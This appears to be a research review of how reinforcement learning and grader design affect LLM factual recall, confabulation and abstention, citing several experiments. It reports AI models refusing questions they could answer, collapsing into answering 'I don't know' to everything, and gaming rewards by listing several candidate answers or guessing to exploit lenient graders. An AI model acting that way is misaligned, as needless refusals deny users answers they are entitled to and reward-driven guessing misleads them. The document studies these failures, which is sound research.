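In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the fact behind each PopQA question appears in text. They counted how often the question's entity and answer occurred close together in Dolma, an open corpus that stands in for the undisclosed training data of the Qwen3 models they studied. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions that it had failed in three attempts and whose entity and answer never occurred together. They tested it on 208 questions that it had also failed, but whose entity and answer occurred together more than 100 times.

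The two sets also covered different relations. The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions asked mostly for composers, parents, capitals and birthplaces. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%). After supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions, it answered only two correctly. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

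The researchers picked questions that the model had failed, so its starting score was zero, though it might have answered some of them correctly on another attempt. The near-zero result after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect was small. A more serious weakness is that the reward only required an accepted answer to appear somewhere in the response, so the model could also get the reward by naming several candidates.

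The experiment supports the idea that training on some facts improves recall of unrelated ones, but the improvement was on common facts. Developers who can check answers only about well-known subjects would need training on common facts to improve recall of rare ones, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

The researchers also varied the training method. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, with no penalty for the rest. When the researchers sampled these answers once, before training, the model scored 2.4% on the test. When they drew new samples before every batch, it scored 9.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 10.1% with GRPO. This suggests that the model benefits more from training on its own current answers than from penalties for wrong ones.

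Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.4% on Natural Questions after GRPO but only 36.7% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a difference they attribute to GRPO's penalties for wrong answers. However, they refreshed their samples once per pass through the training data instead of before every batch, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' test was also small enough to miss a difference of several points.

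### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Training that improves recall of some facts could still damage recall of others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning (GRPO), scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the other scores considerably.

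The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the size of the loss and settled on the distance

D = E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and the average runs over questions from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well. This is convenient for developers, who can compute the distance without testing everything the model used to know.

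Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it is on-policy, which means that the model trains on answers sampled from its current self. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, such training ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always earn the reward. (The proof measures distance in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.)

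Suppose a model answers "Florence" 20% of the time, "Florence, Italy" 5% of the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers. The always-correct policy closest to this model keeps the ratio between the two right answers, so it says "Florence" 80% of the time and "Florence, Italy" 20% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on texts that say "Firenze" would push the model towards a word it hardly ever used.

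The length of this shortest move depends on how often the starting model already earns the reward. If it does so with probability p, the distance for that question is

KL = log(1/p).

This distance is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Training a model to recall facts it rarely recalls therefore moves it the furthest, but Yang and colleagues found questions about such facts to be the most useful for training. If distance does predict forgetting, training heavily on these questions may make the model more likely to forget other facts.

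A small distance doesn't guarantee truthful answers either. Suppose the policy answers a question about an obscure poet correctly 10% of the time and confabulates 50% of the time, and the grader accepts both kinds of answer. Then p is 60% and the shortest move is only about 0.5, but the trained policy confabulates in five of six answers. The forgetting argument is thus compatible with the confabulation view.

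*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the average on other tasks almost unchanged. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference, so the penalty does not explain the result.

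As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fresh samples mattered. Supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a good deal when it generated them only once, before training. Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy training preserves more, but not that distance reliably measures forgetting, because the link between the two did not always hold in their own experiments.

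Both teams measured forgetting with benchmarks that say little about rare entities:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | Both |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Both |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Shenfeld and colleagues |
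| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Chen and colleagues |
| Countdown | Arithmetic puzzles | Chen and colleagues |
| WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest | Safe responses to harmful requests | Chen and colleagues |

These benchmark results make a large general loss of knowledge less likely. But none of the benchmarks is designed to test facts about rare entities, so a model could keep its scores on all of them and still lose the ability to name an obscure bridge's designer.

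### The lack of improvement on SimpleQA

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference on SimpleQA's hard questions, although it should help there too if it makes stored facts easier to recall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards. If a model has a 4% chance of answering each question correctly, all five sampled answers will be wrong about 82% of the time, and when they are, the question provides no training signal for GRPO.

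Scarce rewards can't be the whole explanation, though, because training on the other datasets provided plenty of rewards and the improvement in recall still didn't carry over to SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that models of this size don't know most of the answers in SimpleQA. If so, the result is compatible with the recall view, but it limits the view to facts that a model has stored and can occasionally produce. Small models may not meet those conditions for many facts about rare entities.

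Larger models may have more stored facts that reinforcement learning can make easier to recall. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports SimpleQA scores of 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family. But R1 went through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and V3 is not the exact model R1 started from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

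### Graders that lack the answer

Unlike a narrow reward model, Yang and colleagues' grader always had the reference answer. When they replaced it with a program that rewarded only exact matches with that answer, the gains on Natural Questions shrank from 12.7–16.2 points to 1.4–3.7 points. The answer key was the same, so most of the benefit was lost because the program rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

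That experiment did not test false acceptances, the main concern of the confabulation view. A defender of the recall view could reply that developers don't need to grade obscure answers. They could train with an answer key on well-known subjects and rely on the general improvement in recall to extend to rare ones. The transfer between datasets makes this plausible, but testing it would require training a model only on common entities and breaking down its results on rare ones by popularity.

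### Reasoning models that lost accuracy

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, provide another test. Developers train most of them largely on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Yao and colleagues compared such models with their starting models or with non-reasoning versions. These are some of the percentages of right answers:

| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
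|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
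| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on its own makes models more prone to hallucination, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning makes them less so. But their figures show only accuracy, and a lower score could come from more confabulations, more abstentions or unusable output. They also compare the models trained by reinforcement learning alone with their actual starting models, whereas for Qwen3-32B they compare the same finished model with its reasoning switched off and on.

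Results were more favourable on PopQA, where Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of released models. When asked for a direct answer, the reasoning model scored 3 to 13 points higher than the ordinary one in seven pairs and practically tied in the eighth. Telling the ordinary models to recall related facts before answering removed much of the difference. This raised DeepSeek-V3 from 43.0% to 56.9%, matching DeepSeek-R1 with the same prompt. The weights evidently already held many of the answers the ordinary models had missed, as the recall view predicts. But the paired models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as observational.

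Differences in reward may explain why some reasoning models lost accuracy while Yang and colleagues' models gained it. Rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems does not directly train it to recall the birthplace of a minor poet. The losses are therefore compatible with the claim that rewarding correct facts improves recall, but they count against any assumption that reinforcement learning preserves factual answers whatever it rewards.

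MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its accuracy on TriviaQA, which is also hard to reconcile with the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Its training may have moved it much further from its starting point than Shenfeld and colleagues' training moved their 3-billion-parameter model. Alternatively, the model may still contain the facts. Yao and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone tend to repeat a flawed line of thought or give a final answer that doesn't match their own reasoning, and either problem can lead to a wrong answer even when the model can still recall the fact.

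## The view that scoring rules decide whether a model guesses or abstains

A model's accuracy can also rise or fall because it guesses more or less often. On the scoring-rule view, whether a model guesses depends on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students sitting an exam where blanks and wrong answers both score zero, so a student who is unsure should always write something. The paper's formal argument covers any grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

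Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. A model that always guesses would therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks train their models to guess. They did not train any models to test this, so evidence for it has to come from other work.

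### Why guesses about rare facts are usually wrong

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers call a birthday an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person predicts it. A model that has not memorised the date has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

For such facts, they prove a lower bound on the error rate of a model that has only been through pre-training:

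error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things are true. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms add up to about 0.02. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

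Facts that appear once in the training text matter because their share is a good estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. The text usually states a birthday where one is called for, so a model that imitates it does the same, even when it hasn't seen the right date. Some rare facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A poet's nationality is partly predictable from her name, so a model will guess it correctly more often than her birthday.

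Kalai and colleagues think such errors are avoidable after further training, because a model can always abstain. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that every model must hallucinate on some questions. But their proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, so it does not rule out a model that says "I don't know".

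### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong one earns b, and an abstention earns c, with a greater than b. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p·a + (1 − p)·b on average. This is more than c when

p > (c − b) / (a − b).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. The table applies it to a question about a rare entity that the model answers correctly one time in ten.

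| Rewards for right / wrong / abstaining | Threshold | Average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| +2 / −3 / 0 | 0.6 | −2.5 | 0 | Abstain |

A model that maximises its reward will answer every time under the first set of rewards, and it will confabulate nine times in ten. Under the other two sets, it will abstain, giving up one right answer for every nine wrong ones it avoids.

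Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. Rewards of 1/0/0.5 are therefore equivalent to +1/−1/0. Kalai and colleagues derive the penalty from the threshold, proposing that benchmarks state a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

The threshold describes the policy that earns the most reward, but training does not necessarily produce that policy. To apply the threshold to new questions, the model also needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right.

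### When the grader makes mistakes

The same reasoning extends to an imperfect grader. The calculation that follows is an illustration with invented acceptance rates, not a published result. Suppose the grader accepts right answers with probability B and wrong ones with a lower probability A. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and an abstention earns c. Answering then earns p·B + (1 − p)·A on average, so it is better than abstaining when

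p > (c − A) / (B − A).

With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the threshold moves as follows:

| Grader | Right answers accepted (B) | Wrong answers accepted (A) | Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| Somewhat lenient | 95% | 30% | 0.31 | Answer if at least about a third likely to be right |
| Very lenient | 95% | 55% | −0.13 | Always answer |
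| Somewhat strict | 70% | 5% | 0.69 | Answer if more than about two-thirds likely to be right |
| Very strict | 40% | 2% | 1.26 | Always abstain |

If A is greater than c, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher on average than abstaining, so the model should always guess. If B is less than c, even an answer that is certain to be right scores lower, so the model should always abstain. What the model knows doesn't matter in either case. If abstaining scores zero, the threshold can't rise above zero, and making the grader stricter will not teach the model to abstain.

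On obscure subjects, a grader may accept right and wrong answers equally often. The expected reward for answering then depends on the grader's acceptance rate, not on whether the answer is correct. At an acceptance rate of 60% the model should always guess, and at 40% it should always abstain. Training could therefore produce either confabulation or the abstention that Badhe and colleagues predict, depending on how often the grader accepts answers it can't verify.

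In Yue and Vance's experiments, abstaining earned a reward of 0.5. Models trained with a lenient judge learned to answer every question, but models trained with strict judges refused most questions about the capitals of former states. The strict judges accepted only 13–45% of correct answers to those questions.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Kang and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule alone can make a model guess. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO under two sets of rewards, both of which gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, which puts the threshold for answering at 0. The second gave 0 for abstaining, which puts it at 0.6. The models could abstain by saying "I don't know" on TriviaQA and by choosing a fifth option, E, on MMLU. A random guess among the other four options earns −1.75 on average, which is more than abstaining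 earns under the first set of rewards but less than it earns under the second.

On familiar questions, both models favoured the right answer. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly abstained. The researchers kept the rest of the training the same, so this is good evidence that the reward for abstaining caused the difference. Both rewards also depended on the true answer, so accurate grading did not prevent guessing.

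Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a language model as the grader. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The other, which they call TruthRL, gave 0 for abstaining, so its threshold was 0.5. They tested the models on CRAG and three other datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the average results without retrieved documents:

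| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1 for abstaining | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

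Penalising abstention produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. The Llama model penalised for abstaining had 5.7 points more right answers and 42.8 points more wrong ones than the Llama model that could abstain without penalty. Only about 12% of its additional answers were therefore right, far below the threshold of 0.5. For Qwen the figure is about 15%. These averages do not separate rare entities from common ones, but such a low success rate is what one would expect from guesses about rare entities.

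Some of the accuracy gains that support the recall view could also come from extra guesses, because Yang and colleagues gave no reward for abstaining. But their prompt always asked for an entity, so their models may have had few abstentions to turn into guesses. Extra guessing also wouldn't explain why the most improved questions were those the untrained model already answered correctly in many of its samples.

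Wei and colleagues also tried three rewards for abstaining on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents. If the threshold rule is right, a higher reward should produce more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, and it did:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

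They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it led to the highest truthfulness score, which they define as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score weights right answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as the recommended reward does, so it tends to favour that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

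In another run on CRAG, Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based program. The trained model then gave almost no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions. The calculation for imperfect graders may explain this result. With rewards of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, abstaining is always best if the grader accepts fewer than half of the right answers, and a program that compares text could easily reject that many. Exact matching did less damage in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where abstaining earned nothing and the rewards gave the models no incentive to stop answering.

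### Needless refusals

Critics commonly object that rewarding abstention teaches models to withhold answers they know. The *TruthRL* results give some reason for concern. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, Qwen's share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it abstained on 91% of questions.

Some of this loss is intended. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and the threshold is 50%, it should abstain under the rule, even though this loses some correct answers. The objection is stronger when a model refuses questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold. An average doesn't separate the two cases, and both look like lost knowledge on a test that counts only right answers.

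Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that training can overshoot the threshold until the model refuses nearly everything. They consider rewards of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which put the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). In their simplified model, the policy answers with probability σ(v), and training changes v in proportion to

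σ′(v) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average reward for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor σ′(v) equals σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

If the model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training pushes v down. If the model relies on a shared signal to decide whether to answer, v also falls on questions it usually gets right. Once answers are rare, the factor σ′(v) makes both the reward and the KL penalty too weak to bring them back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to improve.

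Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this collapse, as their theory predicts. Yue and Vance also report a collapse with a reward based on the answer key. Four of their six Qwen2.5-7B runs on Natural Questions ended with the model saying "I don't know" to everything. Before training, that model scored 50.7 out of 100 on new questions, hardly more than the 50 it would have earned by always abstaining.

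Collapse is not inevitable, though. Before training, Wei and colleagues' models were wrong more often than right on CRAG, so they too would have lost points by answering everything. Yet with a language-model grader, they still answered many questions after training. Che and colleagues' proofs rely on simplifying assumptions that ordinary language models do not meet, which may explain the difference.

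GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. When a model rarely answers, a group of G samples contains at most one answer, and the rest are abstentions, which score 0. After GRPO's scaling, the advantage of that answer is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the threshold for answering is 0.5 instead of the intended 0.82. A model that is right 10% of the time should abstain under either penalty, but one that is right 70% of the time would learn to answer when the developers wanted it to abstain.

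Other researchers try to prevent needless refusals by varying the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (2026) sets it according to how many of the model's attempts at a question were right. The reward is +1 if all of them failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded. By the threshold rule, however, the model should still switch from abstaining to answering when its chance of being right reaches 0.5, as with *TruthRL*. The change only widens the difference in reward between answering and abstaining on either side of that threshold. For models that search for information before answering, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on an earlier estimate of how likely the model is to be right, then adjusts it during training if the model abstains too much or too little.

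Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and it earns a reward for being right plus a score of 1 − (outcome − confidence)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the model maximises this score by stating its true chance of being right. Developers choose a confidence threshold at deployment and hide answers below it. If the model is right about a rare entity one time in ten, it should ideally answer with 10% confidence. Most users would not see that answer, but developers could recover it by lowering the threshold, without retraining.

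## What a model takes over from its grader's mistakes

A grader scores only answers to the training questions, which cover very few rare entities. Its mistakes can therefore damage answers about rare entities widely only if the model generalises from them to questions it never trained on. The confabulation view assumes that the model learns a general habit of making things up. But the model might instead memorise the wrongly rewarded answer to each question and learn nothing more general.

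Yue and Vance tested how grader mistakes affect models in 814 training runs. When the grader rewarded a wrong answer, the models mostly repeated it only for the same question. But when the grader rejected correct answers to one kind of question, the models almost entirely stopped answering questions of that kind.

### How the experiment compared graders

Each standard run trained either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 750 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA or Natural Questions, going through each question about five times. The trained model then answered roughly 750 new questions from the same dataset. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a rejected answer, with a KL penalty.

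Three of the graders were well informed: the answer key, a judge with the reference answer in its prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model that judged without a reference. Five weaker open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, also judged without a reference. The researchers also built graders whose mistakes they chose, so they could change one kind of mistake at a time.

Each judge's strictness settings, called cuts, are named for how many answers the judge accepts. At the 50% and 35% cuts, it accepts 50% and 35% of the untrained model's answers. At the key-matched cut, it accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

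A very strict judge has to reject right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts only a share A, it rejects at least

1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. Llama was right on 83% of its PopQA answers before training, so even a perfectly informed judge would reject about 58% of its right answers at the 35% cut. Judges can still differ in which right answers they reject. To separate that choice from strictness, Yue and Vance trained other models on the answer key with random rejections added, and compared models that abstained about equally often.

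### Wrong answers stay with their questions

After training, a model's own judge accepted the model's wrong answers to the training questions 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so only about 9% of the effect carried over.

One of the hand-built graders rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong question-and-answer pairs. After training, 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions came from the rewarded set, compared with 35–36% on new questions, which is what chance would produce. Repetition mattered more than the length of training. When Yue and Vance held the number of visits to each question fixed, 100 extra steps added almost nothing.

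The graders' correct knowledge hardly carried over either. For every hundred new questions, training with the three well-informed graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers right and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers wrong. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose Llama model gained 16 points on Natural Questions when the grader had the reference answer. But Yue and Vance used only 750 questions, updated a small set of added weights and applied a fairly strong KL penalty, so their result may reflect light training more than the limits of a well-informed grader.

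Some mistakes carried over much more than others. The table gives the effect on new questions as a share of the effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
| Rejected right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that all the judges tend to accept | 26% |
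| Rewarded long answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A model takes over a grader's mistake when the mistake follows a pattern that the model can recognise in the question or in the form of its own answer. Whether the mistake is a false acceptance or a false rejection does not fully explain whether it carries over. Yue and Vance expected false rejections to carry over more because they are easier to predict from the question, but a direct test did not support this. On Natural Questions, models also answered new questions more often when their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer.

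In practice, though, a strict judge's false rejections depended more on the question. If the judge rejected one correct wording, it tended to reject the others too, whereas its false acceptances depended more on the particular answer. Abstention also generalises easily because "I don't know" is the same response to every question, while a false birthplace for one poet can't be reused for the next. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models learn one default response for unfamiliar questions.

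### The capitals of former states

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered twelve correctly before training. At the 35% cut, the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of those correct answers.

To test what the model learned from this, Yue and Vance wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98% of the time when asked about those 187 former states, and 1% of the time when asked about the present-day ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the same judge, the refusal rates were 82% and 4%.

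Strictness explains only part of this loss. When trained with random rejections, Llama refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen refused 19%, although they abstained about as often as the models trained with the four judges. All four judges produced larger losses, 89–98% for Llama and 53–82% for Qwen.

The models also distinguished between former and present-day capitals more sharply than their judges did. Llama refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, but answered most questions about present-day states even where the judge would have rejected the answer. For example, the OLMo-2-13B judge rejected 84% of the former capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones, while the model trained with it refused 89% and 5%, which is close to a rule of refusing the first kind of question and answering the second. The answering threshold for an imperfect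 grader predicts this pattern if the model applies it to each kind of question separately, although Yue and Vance found that a simple expected-reward rule did not explain the differences between judges.

The models could still give most of these answers. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and other refusals, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, usually in the same words as before training.

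### Changing twelve verdicts

A judge's rejections differ from random ones in many ways, so the comparison above does not prove that the rejected capitals caused the loss. Yue and Vance therefore copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve former capitals.

One version of the test used the Qwen judge's rejections at the lenient key-matched cut. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals in the new questions when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Each figure is the average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% with the answers accepted and from 79% to 100% with them rejected.

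The original version used the Mistral-Nemo-12B judge's rejections at the 35% cut, with two runs per setting:

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

For Llama, four rejected answers among 750 training questions were enough to remove most of the category. The 31% in the first row is less certain because it comes from two runs that lost 9% and 54%.

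The model also needs a contrast between the rejected questions and similar ones. Some graders rejected whole other types of question but accepted every right answer about capitals. Models trained with these graders abstained on about two-thirds of all new questions, but refused at most 2% of those about former capitals. When the researchers instead scattered the same number of rejections over all kinds of question, including many about present-day capitals, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones.

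### A second category, and a jury of judges

Former capitals might be a special case, so Yue and Vance chose another kind of question that the judges scored badly, "In what country is X?" The judges had rejected 62% of the right answers that Llama gave almost every time to training questions of this kind. Yue and Vance then ran their saved models on 2,569 fresh PopQA questions.

Llama models trained by strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered before training. Those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. For Qwen, the three figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At the more lenient key-matched cut, however, Llama models trained by judges refused no more country questions than those trained with random rejections. The evidence for this second loss is therefore good only for very strict judges.

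Polling several judges did not cancel out such mistakes, as judges from different developers mostly rejected the same right answers. A majority vote of five judges, with its acceptance rate held at 35%, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals. This led the models to refuse 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions in that category.

Studies of judge panels suggest that this overlap is common. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

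k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open judges at about 3.5, and reports that differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither study used its panel as a training reward.

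A jury may still help if developers make it more lenient. The jury in Yue and Vance's study was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Yue and Vance loosened it until it accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% cut, it rejected two to four of the twelve capitals, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a model with this looser jury.

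### Why overall scores hid the loss

At the 35% cut, models trained by judges withheld 25.5 answers they had known per hundred new questions, compared with about 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. The judges changed which known answers the models withheld but had little effect on how many.

The lost category was also a small part of the test, since only 11 of the 750 new PopQA questions asked for the capital of a former state that Llama knew. If the model abstains on all eleven, its score falls by about 0.7 points out of 100, because each abstention still earns half a point. In the key-matched version of the twelve-verdict test, the models that lost the category abstained on 6% of new questions overall, while those that kept it abstained on 8%. Their average scores differed by 2.6 points, more than Yue and Vance had expected, but finding the source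 of that difference requires a breakdown by kind of question.

A developer could easily mistake the damage for progress. With the Qwen judge at the key-matched cut, Llama gave wrong answers to 6% of new PopQA questions, compared with 18% at the judge's default threshold, and its overall score hardly changed. But it also refused to answer 42% of the questions about former capitals on average across five runs, with a range of 10% to 68%.

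### Alternatives to a strict judge

Developers could keep the lenient judge and raise the reward for "I don't know". When Yue and Vance raised it to 0.85, the models kept most of their recall of former capitals, but the judge still rewarded wrong answers. At that same reward, Qwen abstained about half as often with the lenient judge as with the answer key, and gave twice as many wrong answers.

A more successful alternative used no judge at all. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of them agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, training rewarded only "I don't know". The table compares this own-vote grader with the others. The score is the training reward recalculated with the true answers, on a scale where always abstaining earns 50:

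| Grader | Qwen's score on PopQA | Llama's score on PopQA | Former capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen judge with the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0%, 0% |
| Model's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9%, 11% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
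| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

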